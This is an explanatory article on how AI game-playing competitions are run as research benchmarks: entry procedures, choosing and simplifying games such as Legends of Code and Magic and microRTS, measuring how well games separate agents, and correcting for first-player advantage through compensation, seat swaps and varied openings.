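# How AI game-playing competitions are organised as research benchmarks, and what makes a game fair for comparing agents

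## How a game-playing competition works and what "fair" can mean

In artificial intelligence research, a game-playing competition is a contest in which computer programs, called agents, choose the moves in a game under rules the organiser has published beforehand. Games suit this use because they end in a win, a loss or a score, so comparing agents doesn't depend on personal judgement. A contest that many groups enter can serve as a benchmark, a common test for methods that researchers would otherwise try on different problems. Most academic contests are small. Legends of Code and Magic, a card game that two researchers at the University of Wrocław wrote for AI research, attracted 2,174 submissions in 2018 as a month-long event on the public programming site CodinGame. Kowalski and Miernik (2023), in *Summarizing Strategy Card Game AI Competition*, count only six submissions when it first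 ran as an academic competition the following year.

### From famous matches to repeated contests

The public knows the field mainly through single matches between a machine and a champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, 3½–2½ over six games, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, 4–1. These matches were weak measurements because each had one opponent and a handful of games, and the two sides prepared on different terms. Kasparov argued that he should have had Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM's team had worked on openings with him in mind. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts that dispute and several like it. When a program is built for one game, it is also unclear how much of the skill belongs to the program and how much to its programmers. The International General Game Playing Competition, held annually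 from 2005, addressed this last problem. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) defines its agents as systems that play using only a description of the rules, which they receive when the match starts. The contest drew 10 to 15 entries a year. Because it was annual, Genesereth and Björnsson could also compare agents across years. They report that recent agents easily beat early ones, and they trace the largest improvement to Monte Carlo tree search, a method that rates a move by playing many partly random games to the end and averaging the results. Repeated contests then became more common. The IEEE Conference on Games, an annual academic meeting, hosted a record 18 of them in 2022, though three drew no entries, according to the QMUL Game AI Group (2022) at Queen Mary University of London.

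The IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions* lists nine contests for 2026. Five are for agents that play a particular game well: the card game Tales of Tribute, Pokémon-style battles, Battlesnake (snakes on a grid, each with a view of only the squares around its head), a fighting game, and the word-guessing game Codenames, where the agents cooperate. The fighting game and Codenames contests are for language models only. The other four have different aims. The goal in BotPrize is to make a bot that human judges mistake for a person in a shooting game. Another contest, also judged by humans, is for programs that build a convincing settlement on a Minecraft map they have not seen before. One is for algorithms that adjust tabletop games until they are balanced, and one is for sound design good enough that a player could fight using only sound.

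### The life of an entry

Tales of Tribute is a good example because its organisers publish nearly everything. In the game, which comes from the online role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls Online*, two players start with ten weak cards each and buy better ones from a shared row of five until one has enough points to win. Kowalski, Miernik and colleagues wrote a simulator so that programs could play the game, and they describe it in *Introducing Tales of Tribute AI Competition* (2023).

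A contest at the IEEE Conference on Games begins with a proposal. The conference's *Call for competitions* for 2026 asked organisers for their criteria for winning, how entrants would submit programs and get feedback, and an estimate of how hard it would be to take part. Proposals were due on 19 January, and the Tales of Tribute competition closed to submissions on 10 August.

In between, entrants work from a starter kit. In *Scripts of Tribute Project*, Kowalski, Budzki and colleagues supply the simulator, documentation and some example agents. One example picks moves at random. Another shows how to call the simulator during play to see what a move would lead to; a simulator used this way is called a forward model. Simple agents that organisers supply as a reference point are called baselines. Kowalski and Miernik say they wrote theirs to illustrate the rules and to offer a better training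 opponent than one that plays at random. The QMUL Game AI Group adds that an agent from the tutorial should have no chance of winning but should do something interesting, so that newcomers stay motivated.

The entrant then writes the agent, which for Tales of Tribute needs two functions. One chooses which suits of cards will be in the match. The other receives the visible game state and a list of legal moves, and returns one move. The referee, the organisers' software for running games, calls this second function repeatedly until the agent ends its turn. If the agent returns an illegal move or takes more than ten seconds over a turn, the referee ends the game and records the reason.

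Trial matches come next, mostly on the entrant's own computer. A single command plays a thousand games between two agents. The entrant can also fix the seed, the number that determines a game's random events, to replay a puzzling loss with the same shuffle. Some organisers also run trials. The Codenames contest took test submissions a week before the final deadline, and the fighting-game contest had a midterm round two months before its final. ARC Prize, a 2026 contest on hidden games, runs each submission twice, first to check that the code works and then to score it.

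Each Tales of Tribute participant may have two final entries, each a submitted version of an agent. Participants email the organisers the source code and a short description of the method. The organisers run the final evaluation as a round robin, in which every entry plays every other, on a large number of random seeds. Matches are mirrored, meaning that the referee plays each seed twice and swaps the players' seats in between, so that a lucky deal helps each side once. The number of games grows quickly with the number of entries. Eight entries make 28 pairs, for example, so 500 mirrored seeds per pair would take 28,000 games. The entry with the highest average win rate wins the prize ($500 in 2026), and the organisers publish the agents' code afterwards so that the next year's entrants can study it and try to beat it.

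Other contests end differently. The General Game Playing competition used an open preliminary round to choose eight agents for a knockout. Halite, an online strategy game of 2016–17, had no separate final. *The Design and Implementation of Modern Online Programming Competitions* (Spector and Truell, 2017) describes its ladder, a running ranking in which servers match entries continuously and update the ratings after each game. Anyone could upload an improved version at any time, and whoever led after three months won. More than 1,600 people completed the contest. A ladder keeps entrants busy and informed, but an entry's rank depends on which other entries are competing at the time. In Halite's last days, some entrants programmed their bots never to attack first. When two such bots met in a game, they left each other alone and gained on everyone else, and the rankings fluctuated just as the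 contest closed.

### Three kinds of contestant

In the classic academic contest, entrants write and submit a program, which then plays without human help. The program may use hand-written rules, a search through possible moves, a neural network trained beforehand, or some mixture. Because the contest compares finished programs, it is usually hard to tell from the ranking alone how much of a win comes from the method and how much from the entrant's knowledge of the game. This is one reason organisers ask entrants to describe their programs.

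On Kaggle Game Arena, a platform from Google, the organisers pick general-purpose language models instead of accepting submitted programs, and call a model at every move. Software called a harness turns the state of the game into text and the model's reply into a move. In the chess setup described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and must answer with one move in standard notation. After an illegal answer, the harness reports only that the move was invalid, and a fourth failure in a row loses the game. The models had no tools and ran on their providers' default settings. A specialised chess program such as Stockfish would beat all of them, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, but the point is to see how a model plays a game it wasn't built for. The 2026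 fighting-game contest falls between the two arrangements, because a language model plays but entrants write its prompt or fine-tune it.

In a more recent arrangement, a language model takes the human entrant's place and writes the program that serves as the agent. *CodeClash*, by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), runs for fifteen rounds. In each round, models edit their code for a fixed number of steps and the resulting programs compete. Each model gets the logs before it edits again. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) give a coding model a description of the game, an interface and an empty file, and let it work until it stops. They then test the finished program on held-out instances, which were unavailable during development, with no further calls to the model.

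Game Arena and *CodeClash* both include no-limit Texas hold'em poker, but they give the model different tasks. In Game Arena, the model decides every bet and can see the earlier hands of the session. In *CodeClash*, the model writes a program that makes the bets. A model could be good at one task and poor at the other, so "this model is better at poker" is an incomplete report of either result.

### Three meanings of "fair"

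People may mean different things when they call a contest fair or unfair. Canaan and colleagues offer a general definition from sport, in which a competition is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Which circumstances should not affect the game depends on the contest's purpose, and for research contests it helps to distinguish three meanings of fairness.

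A game gives *equal chances* if two copies of the same agent, playing each other, would each win about half the time. Many games fail this test because moving first is an advantage. Tales of Tribute gives the second player an extra coin to make up for it. Game Arena leaves the rules of chess unchanged and has each model play every opponent 20 times as white and 20 times as black.

*Equal terms* concerns whether the entrants have the same information, computing power and time. For matches between humans and machines, Canaan and colleagues ask whether both sides perceive the game in the same form, act through the same controls at the same speed, and have had the same practice, reference knowledge and computing power. They also consider emotion and common sense, and conclude that full equality would require a machine practically equivalent to a human being. Contests between programs can get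 much closer because the organiser controls the interface and the clock, but preparation is harder to equalise. In the Legends of Code and Magic contests, for example, no agent had a graphics processor while playing, but some had trained on one.

A competition has *validity* if its result measures the ability that the organiser says it measures. Psychologists have long called this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI, as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing under study. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. It also warns about side tasks that get mixed into the score, such as following a strict answer format. In Game Arena's chess harness, for example, a model that sees a good plan but loses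 track of where a bishop stands will forfeit the game after four illegal moves. That penalty is reasonable if chess skill includes keeping the board in mind, but it distorts the result if the organiser wants to measure strategy alone.

A contest can offer equal chances and equal terms and still lack validity. Suppose an organiser wants to compare how well agents plan ahead, and writes a card game for the purpose. Two players each secretly pick ten cards from a list of sixty in the rules, then play out their decks over about twenty turns. All matches are mirrored, and two copies of the same agent split their games evenly. Every entrant gets the card list on the same day, three months to prepare and one second of computing time per move.

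But six of the sixty cards are far too strong. The player who holds more of them wins nine games in ten, even with bad play. One team finds the six by running simulations at home, writes them into its program's deck, and has the program move at random after that. Another team builds an excellent planner that picks its deck by a sensible rule of thumb and ends up with two of the six. The random mover wins about 90 per cent of their games. Nobody has cheated, and the ranking correctly reflects which program is better at this game, but it places the worse planner first. Playing more games would make the organiser more confident in the ranking without correcting this.

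Legends of Code and Magic had a milder problem. Its early versions opened with a draft, in which both players saw the same choices and built a deck by picking one card out of three, thirty times over. Kowalski and Miernik found that agents did extremely well with a fixed ranking of all the cards, worked out in advance, and many entrants on CodinGame simply copied the ranking of the leading players. This made the contest a poor test of deck building, but it was still a usable test of playing with a deck, since the battle that followed seems to have separated strong agents from weak ones. In the first academic edition, Coac and AntiSquid both drafted from a fixed ranking, AntiSquid with some adjustments, yet Coac won 94 per cent of its games and AntiSquid 51. The rankings may have differed in quality, but so did the play. Coac searched ahead through its own moves and its opponent's replies,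 while AntiSquid followed hand-written rules.

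## Choosing a game and simplifying it

An organiser who wants to compare card-playing agents can use a game that people already play or design a smaller one. The Hearthstone AI Competition, which ran from 2018 to 2020, used Hearthstone, a popular commercial card game, and received 30 to 50 submissions a year. Agents played on SabberStone, a simulator whose developers said it covered 98 per cent of the base cards. Kowalski and Miernik report that the developers stopped work on it in 2019, a year before the competition ended. For their own competition, Kowalski and Miernik designed a much smaller game, Legends of Code and Magic, based loosely on the commercial *The Elder Scrolls: Legends*.

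### What a small game makes easier

A copy of a commercial game can omit cards or implement them incorrectly. When organisers invent the game, their program defines the rules, so there is no original for it to differ from. The program may still have bugs, but every entrant can inspect and report them.

Small games also run faster, which matters because agents that learn need a great many practice games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) describes a new engine for Legends of Code and Magic that simulates 443 times as many games per second as gym-locm, the version researchers had been using for training. Rubin wrote the engine alone, using a language model for much of the coding. Writing one for a game with thousands of cards would be a far larger job.

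Simple rules also let a program look further ahead. Kowalski and colleagues point out that in commercial card games, playing a card can have a random outcome, so a program can't list all its legal moves for the turn when the turn begins. If every card has a fixed effect, the program can work out a whole turn exactly and use the remaining time on the opponent's reply. The Hearthstone contest allowed 30 seconds per turn. Legends of Code and Magic allowed 100 or 200 milliseconds, depending on the edition, and its best early agents still searched through the opponent's reply.

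Finally, a competition is easier to enter when its game is small. An agent for Legends of Code and Magic reads and writes plain text, so entrants to the academic contests could use any programming language that ran on a Unix system.

### Legends of Code and Magic

The game has 160 cards, compared with more than 1,000 in *The Elder Scrolls: Legends* and almost 20,000 in *Magic: The Gathering*. In version 1.0, each match opens with a draft in which each player secretly picks one card from three, thirty times.

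A card is either a creature, which stays on the table and fights, or an item, which has a single effect. Every card has a cost in mana, the game's currency. Players have one mana on their first turn and one more on each later turn, up to twelve, and the second player gets a little extra to make up for moving second. Players also draw a card each turn and may hold up to eight. With five mana, a player could summon a three-mana creature and strengthen it with a two-mana item.

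A creature may attack either the opposing player or an opposing creature once per turn, starting the turn after it arrives. When two creatures fight, each loses defence equal to the other's attack value at the same time. If a creature with attack 4 and defence 3 fights one with attack 2 and defence 4, the second dies and the first survives with defence 1. Some creatures have special abilities. For example, a creature with *guard* must be attacked before anything else, one with *charge* can attack on the turn it arrives, and one with *lethal* kills any creature it damages. Green items improve a player's own creatures and red ones weaken the opponent's. Blue items do the same as red but can also hit the opposing player directly.

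Each player starts with 30 health and loses when it reaches zero. A player whose health falls to 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 draws an extra card on the next turn, which helps the player who is behind. After 50 turns the game treats both decks as empty, and a player who cannot draw loses health instead, so every match eventually ends.

All card effects are deterministic, so the only chance element during the battle is the order in which the cards are drawn. The opponent's deck and hand are hidden. Rubin estimates that at the start of a battle in the game's last version, there are about 2<sup>101</sup> possibilities for what the opponent holds and will draw, whereas a player of Texas hold'em has to consider 1,326 possible pairs of cards. Kowalski and Miernik therefore removed most of the rules but kept the main difficulty of the genre, planning around hidden cards.

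### microRTS as a stand-in for StarCraft

Kowalski and Miernik wanted their game to do for Hearthstone contests what microRTS had done for StarCraft contests. StarCraft is a commercial real-time strategy game, in which players gather resources, build and fight without taking turns. In microRTS, two players do this on a small grid. Workers fetch resources and put up buildings, bases produce more workers, and barracks produce soldiers. A player wins by destroying everything the opponent has.

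The microRTS competition began in 2017. In *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues (2018) explain that building a StarCraft agent takes so much engineering that it gets in the way of research. microRTS keeps what they saw as the core of the problem. An agent has to give orders to all its units about ten times a second, and the number of possible moves multiplies with each unit's options. Researchers have counted more than 10<sup>22</sup> possible moves in microRTS on a 16×16 map, compared with about 35 in a typical chess position and about 180 in Go.

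The organisers also supplied a forward model with microRTS, so entrants do not have to build their own. StarCraft does not readily provide one, and researchers who wanted to search ahead had to approximate it. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) does this for battles only, by treating units as if they could not move and tracking just their damage and hit points. Ontañón and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the model means the contest does nothing to encourage methods that learn a forward model or work without one, even though none will be available in most practical applications.

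Small games also let ordinary laboratories use learning methods. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in about 60 hours on one machine with a single graphics processor. On the one map it had trained on, it could defeat all the agents from earlier microRTS contests that they tried. Training AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat professionals at StarCraft II, took 3,072 cores of Google's AI chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores for 44 days. AlphaStar was the greater achievement, but few university groups could attempt training on that scale.

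The first MicroRTS contest had separate tracks for games with random outcomes and for games with hidden parts of the map, since StarCraft has both, but few people entered them. By 2025 the MicroRTS AI Competition had dropped its less popular tracks and offered only a fully visible game without randomness. Entrants' preferences had made this substitute for StarCraft simpler than its designers intended. StarCraft itself is still used, and AIIDE's *call for starcraft ai competition* announces the eighteenth annual contest for 2026.

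### What simplification costs

Removing rules can leave players with nothing to decide in part of a game. Agents drafted well in Legends of Code and Magic by using a fixed ranking of cards, even though Kowalski and Miernik (2020) calculate in *Evolutionary Approach to Collectible Card Game Arena Deckbuilding using Active Genes* that the draft has about 1.33 × 10<sup>198</sup> possible sequences of offers. The size of a game's decision space is therefore a poor guide to how much skill it needs.

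A more serious worry is that success in the small game may not carry over to the large one. The call for the 2025 microRTS contest, IEEE CoG's *MicroRTS Competition*, suggests that entrants practise in microRTS before they compete in "real" strategy games. The evidence that this works is indirect. Ontañón and colleagues found that simple hand-written agents did very well on conventional microRTS maps, and they note that such agents also dominated the StarCraft contests. Similar kinds of agent succeeded in both games, but no particular method was moved from one to the other in this comparison.

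Card games provide a direct test. ByteDance's agent ByteRL won the last Legends of Code and Magic competition, in 2022. It learned by playing against earlier versions of itself and used one neural network both to choose the deck and to play the battle. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) then applied the same training method to Hearthstone in *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques*.

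Hearthstone players choose a hero before they build a deck. The team first let the network learn this choice too, but it settled on a single hero and played the others badly, so they assigned heroes at random instead. The original method had valued a win slightly less the further away it was, and removing this discount alone raised the win rate by about 7 percentage points. With all the improvements, the new agent won 73.6 per cent of its games against an agent trained by the original method. It also won every best-of-five match against a Hearthstone streamer who had once ranked in the top ten in China.

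This is good evidence that a training method can transfer to a larger game with some fixes, although the team trained a new agent from scratch. The larger game still differed somewhat from the commercial one, with three heroes, about 350 cards and rules close to those of April 2015, and the agent was tested against only one human opponent. For a research contest, though, the method matters most, and a toy game from 2018 led to one that worked on a much larger game.

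### Telling whether a game separates agents

A game can be fast and complete and still be a bad choice if all the agents get the same result. In the 2017 microRTS contest, the five agents had trouble finding each other on the largest map in the track with hidden information, and every game there ended in a draw.

Organisers can check for this by comparing a baseline with the best entry. In the 2022 edition of Legends of Code and Magic, ByteRL won 84 per cent of its games, the next two entries won 75 and 68 per cent, and a baseline that made most of its choices at random won 1.3 per cent. The gap was much smaller in the main track of the first microRTS contest, where the winner had a win ratio of 0.682 and a scripted baseline that simply builds a barracks and keeps sending out light soldiers had 0.672. Ontañón and colleagues remark that a person could easily beat such a script. The script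 did best on the four conventional maps and poorly on four unusual ones, where agents that searched ahead did better. These large differences mostly cancelled out in the average.

Average win rates also depend on who else is playing. The stronger of the organisers' two baselines won 28 per cent of its games at one 2020 edition of Legends of Code and Magic and 17 per cent at the other. The baseline hadn't changed, but the organisers had left the previous year's agents out of the second contest, and the remaining opponents were harder to beat. If the gap between agents' win rates narrows from one edition to the next, the cause may therefore be a change of opponents rather than the game itself.

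Organisers can also check how much luck contributes to the results. The random baseline's 1.3 per cent shows that an agent with no plan almost never won through good cards alone. Ontañón and colleagues compared the same microRTS agents with and without randomness in combat. The top two finished in the same order with almost the same win ratios, though one search agent that assumed a predictable game did worse with randomness. Luck matters more when agents are close in strength, and organisers can then reduce its effect by running more games.

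If a game's champion already plays almost perfectly, better methods cannot show up in the results. Legends of Code and Magic clearly has room for improvement over its champion, ByteRL. Rubin trained a network to imitate the 2022 runner-up and added a search that tries out plans against guesses at the opponent's hidden cards. In battles where both sides had identical decks, the network alone won 26.8 per cent of its games against ByteRL. With search, it won 51.35 per cent of 10,000 games, though it used more memory than the contest allowed and so couldn't have been an official entry.

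*Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024) gives stronger evidence that ByteRL, though far ahead of the other entries, was a long way from perfect play. Haluška and Schmid trained an opponent specifically to exploit ByteRL, and according to Rubin it won about 90 per cent of the time. If the two sides had equal chances, a perfect player would not lose more than half its games to anyone.

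### When many games rank agents alike

Some contests use a whole suite of games so that entrants can't specialise in one. The best-studied suite is General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a collection of more than 100 small arcade-style games that has supported a competition since 2014. Running a large suite takes a lot of computation, which is only worthwhile if the games reveal different things about the agents.

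In *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018) measured how well 108 games distinguish between 27 agents. They collected almost four million playthroughs, or about 1,370 for each agent on each game. Their measure is based on how much an agent's average result on a game narrows down which of the 27 agents it was.

To work this out, they treat each agent's results on a game as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. If the true agent is *a*, then the weight they give to the guess *b* is

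exp(−(μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>)² / 2s²) / s, where s = σ<sub>a</sub> + σ<sub>b</sub>.

They scale these weights to add up to one across all the agents, which turns them into probabilities. Two agents that average 0.49 and 0.50 are then easy to confuse, while two that average 0.1 and 0.9 are not, unless their results vary widely. A game's information gain is the uncertainty about the agent's identity before seeing the result minus the average uncertainty afterwards. With 27 equally likely agents, the starting uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 27, or about 4.75 bits. A game that always identified the agent would score 4.75 bits, and one that revealed only which half of the agents it belonged to would score about 1 bit.

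The best single game, *freeway*, gave 1.89 bits of information when the researchers used both wins and points. In another game, *invest*, every agent always loses, so wins give no information, but points alone gave 1.62 bits. A game may therefore separate agents well under one scoring rule and not at all under another. The researchers then built a set of games by repeatedly adding whichever one contributed the most information. Four games reached 4.23 bits, 89 per cent of the maximum, and ten reached 4.68. *Intersection*, the third most informative game on its own, wasn't among the ten, probably because it plays so much like *freeway*.

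Four games may still be too few for a contest, because the measure captures only whether agents get different results, not which of them is better. The agents' rankings sometimes differed sharply between games. In one group of games, where points come only near the end, the agents that scored well tended to score badly elsewhere. Stephenson and colleagues found that an organiser could make nearly any of the 27 agents the winner by choosing the games. The most informative set of games also depends on the agents tested, since a game that is too hard for all of today's agents may separate later ones.

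Ties for first place are common too. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2025) found more than one top agent on 26 of the 108 GVGAI games. In Ludii, a collection of board games and puzzles, agents tied for first on 370 of 1,085 games, but these agents were 29 variants of one search program and so more likely to tie. In both collections, most agents won a given game either almost always or almost never. Such a game can separate strong agents from weak ones but can't rank the agents within each group.

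### GENSTRAT: generating games and spreading them out

An organiser can generate new games and select those that differ, instead of choosing among existing ones. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, first posted May 2026) did this for language models. Its program assembles two-player, poker-like betting games from parts such as betting rounds, auctions, card swaps and chances to peek at the opponent's hand, and it also writes the rulebook. In one game, which uses eight cards, players bet, may pay to peek, and sometimes simultaneously choose "press", "hold" or "bluff". The highest total at the end wins, with three points added for a pair of jacks and three subtracted for each king.

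The team accepted 2,000 of the 12,351 generated games. They rejected a game if random players needed more than ten moves each on average, if one seat won more than 65 per cent of the deals that had a winner, or if parts of the rules hardly ever came into play. From the 2,000, they picked 50 by farthest-point sampling. They placed every game in a space according to six preliminary measures of complexity, and each new pick was the game farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. They then described the 50 on five revised axes, which they calculated from simulated play without using any results from language models.

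| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the best choice now depends on later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much the value of each choice depends on who the opponent is |
| Information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best move costs |

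Twelve models played 20,206 mirrored matches. Nine played in April and May, and three newer ones joined in September. The team rated each model in chips per game, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts the margin between them. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72, though its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56. The ratings spanned about 3.3 chips, 2 of which separated Llama from the model above it.

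Harder games separated the models more. On the eight most complex, the gap between best and worst grew to 5.6 chips. This figure is partly circular, because the team had used the models' results to weight the axes of complexity. When they selected eight games by temporal contingency alone, which doesn't depend on those results, the gap was still 5.2. Part of the growth came from higher stakes. After adjusting for these, the gap on the hardest games was 1.35 times the gap on all fifty. Even on these games, the top six models were too close to rank.

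The team could calculate perfect play for 27 of the games. Against a perfect opponent, the five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Those games still distinguish weak models from strong ones but leave the leading models almost no room to improve. An organiser with a game generator can then produce harder games.

As with GVGAI, a few games ranked the models much as the full set did. Rankings from random selections of 12 games typically had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from all 50. The ranking also correlated with results on games that the models had not played before, at 0.96 for ten new betting games and 0.83 for ten card games without betting. On six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, the correlation was 0.95 for the combined results and between 0.66 and 0.88 for individual games.

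Shadarevian and colleagues used LMArena, a general leaderboard for chatbots, to check whether all these games simply reward the models that are better at everything. Among models with similar LMArena standing, success at the betting games still predicted success at the six others, with a correlation of 0.90. But they compared only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.

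## Giving both sides an equal chance

Few two-player games give both sides the same chance of winning. In chess and Go, the player who moves first is usually more likely to beat an equal opponent, which is called first-player advantage. In other games the two sides have different roles, such as when a few players lie about who they are and the rest try to catch them. An organiser who ignores these differences may rank an agent higher just because it had the better side.

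### Measuring the advantage

Organisers can measure one side's advantage by letting the same agent play both sides of many games. Both sides then have equal skill, so any lasting difference in results comes from the sides themselves. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports such a test with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. In 10,000 games at one second per move, White, who moves first, scored 51.8 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. The advantage is larger in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that White scored 57.5 per cent in 10,000 games that the program Obscuro played against itself.

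These figures depend on the agent and the time limit as well as on the game. When AlphaZero had a minute per move, White's score fell to 50.8 per cent. White still had an advantage, but it rarely led to a win. *Fairer Chess* (2021) reports that 98 per cent of these games were draws and that White won 86 per cent of the rest.

A win rate alone can also mislead, because it can fall when draws become more common. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had the chess program Stockfish play itself at three strength settings. White won 51.0 per cent of games at the lowest setting and 42.4 per cent at the highest. This fall does not show that moving first had become a drawback, since Black also won less often as draws rose from 1.1 to 16.2 per cent.

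### Compensation in the rules

The best-known remedy for the first-move advantage is komi, the extra points White receives in Go for moving second. Komi is usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. *Pgx* (2023), a set of fast game simulators for research, uses 6.5 by default on both the 19×19 and 9×9 boards.

However, the right komi depends on the size of the board and the strength of the players. *SAI* (2019) estimates from self-play that 7 points is fair on a 9×9 board, meaning that perfect play would end in a tie. If so, under perfect play Black wins by half a point with a komi of 6.5 and loses by half a point with 7.5, so no komi can both rule out ties and be exactly fair. On smaller boards, the fair komi does not change steadily with size. The Go programmer lightvector, in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, lists probable values under Chinese scoring of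 9 points for 3×3, 2 for 4×4, 25 for 5×5 and 4 for 6×6. An organiser who shrinks a board to save computing time therefore has to work out the komi again. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, note that the right komi rises as players get stronger, presumably because weak players gain less from moving first.

Legends of Code and Magic compensates the second player for going second by giving them one extra mana each turn until they spend all their mana in a single turn. Both players also draft from the same cards, but this doesn't make their positions identical. Kowalski and Miernik describe an entry that drafted with one neural network when playing first and another when playing second, which makes sense if some cards are worth more to one player than to the other.

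Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, tested whether compensating players with points can keep a ranking correct when nobody changes seats. They had the winner of a 2022 mahjong contest play 557,056 games against copies of itself. The first of the four seats won 26.19 per cent of games and the last won 22.45 per cent. The team then adjusted scores to cancel each seat's average gain or loss, deducting 1.0 points per game from the first seat and adding 1.1 to the last.

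To provide a correct ranking for comparison, four strong agents played each of 1,024 deals in all 24 possible seatings. With fixed seats and no compensation, the third- and fourth-best agents swapped places in the ranking. Compensation restored the correct order, but not the size of the gaps between agents. The best agent averaged 2.32 points per game in its fixed seat, even after compensation was deducted, and only 0.84 in the full rotation.

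Players can also settle the compensation between themselves. Under the pie rule, one player makes the first move and the other then decides which side to take. The first player looks for a balanced opening, because the opponent will take over a very strong one. Cauwet and colleagues construct a game with one opening that almost always wins for whoever plays it. Averaged over both seats, the stronger player in this game wins 50.005 per cent of the time without the pie rule and 75 per cent with it.

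The rule also helped in some real games. In Y, where players try to connect all three sides of a board, it widened the gap between the strongest and weakest of seven programs from 947 to 1,186 points on Elo, the chess rating scale. It made almost no difference on the smallest board of NoGo, a relative of Go. These calculations assume that every program picks its opening and side perfectly. In a contest, the programs would make those choices themselves, so the ranking would partly reflect how well they judge an opening.

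A more radical option is to abolish turns. *Go-Go-Go* (2026) describes a version of Go in which neither player has the opening move, so it needs no komi.

### Swapping seats

Compensating the disadvantaged player requires a good estimate of the advantage, and an estimate based on one agent may be wrong for the agents that enter. Swapping seats avoids this problem. In one track of CoG 2025's *VGC AI Competition*, players command random teams of Pokémon-like creatures and exchange teams during the rounds. Kowalski and Miernik also mirrored their matches, even though the game already gave extra mana as compensation.

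Swapping seats stops the better seat from favouring either agent, but it doesn't make a lopsided game informative, as a simple model shows. Let *d* be the skill gap between two agents and *h* the advantage of moving first. The stronger agent wins with probability σ(*d* + *h*) when it moves first and σ(*d* − *h*) when it moves second, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

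Suppose *d* = 0.4. In an even game, where *h* = 0, the stronger agent wins 59.9 per cent of the time from either seat. If *h* = 2, it wins 91.7 per cent of games moving first and 16.8 per cent moving second, so with fixed seats the result would depend mostly on which agent moved first. Averaged over both seats, the stronger agent wins 54.2 per cent, which still puts it ahead, but by much less than in the even game.

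| Seat advantage *h* | First player's wins between equals | Stronger agent moving first | Stronger agent moving second | Average | Mirrored matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 1× |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 35.4% | 57.8% | 1.3× |
| 2 | 88.1% | 91.7% | 16.8% | 54.2% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 2.7% | 50.7% | 15× |

The last column gives the number of mirrored matches that provide the same certainty as one match in an even game. This number grows with the variance of the results and shrinks with the square of the stronger agent's lead. In an even game, the stronger agent averages 1.197 wins per mirrored match, a lead of 0.197 over an equal split. With *h* = 2, the lead is only 0.085, which would require 5.4 times as many matches if the variance stayed the same. But 78 per cent of mirrored matches now end with one win each, up from 48 per cent, so the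 variance falls from 0.481 to 0.216 and the factor is about 2.4. An organiser who wants the lead to be twice its standard error would need about 120 mirrored matches instead of 50.

For agents close in strength, if the first player wins a fraction *p* of games between equals and there are no draws, the number of matches needed is multiplied by about 1/(4*p*(1 − *p*)). A first-player win rate of 55 per cent adds only 1 per cent to the number of matches. The 65 per cent limit that Shadarevian and colleagues set for their generated betting games adds 10 per cent. Swapping sides therefore corrects for small advantages with few extra matches.

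It does not fix a badly skewed game. More matches can make up for the smaller lead, but the agents still make most of their decisions in positions that are already won or lost. The few wins from the weaker seat may then depend on an unusual skill, such as setting traps from a losing position. The model also assumes that moving first is worth the same to every agent, which may not be true.

### Varied starting positions

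Swapping sides is less useful if every game begins the same way. In the chess contest on Kaggle Game Arena, the language models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second version that started from 20 popular openings. The ranking barely changed, although the top two models, which were very close, swapped places.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) also chooses its entrants' openings and deliberately makes many of them unfair. The standard starting position favours White by 0.15 to 0.20 on the scale chess programs use, where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn. When closely matched top programs start from positions this even and have plenty of time, they draw almost 90 per cent of their games. TCEC's organisers argue that luck could decide a final with 95 draws in 100 games, since the winner might have won three games and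 the loser two.

In TCEC's Premier League, most openings therefore favour one side by 0.5 to 0.8. For the 2025 final, the typical figure was around 1, which Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes as the boundary between a win and a draw. Each program plays each opening from both sides, so a better program can win with the favoured side and draw with the other, taking the pair 1½–½. Stockfish's developers adopted similar openings to test changes to their program. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl, who compiled the set, expected draws to fall from around 90 to around 50 per cent.

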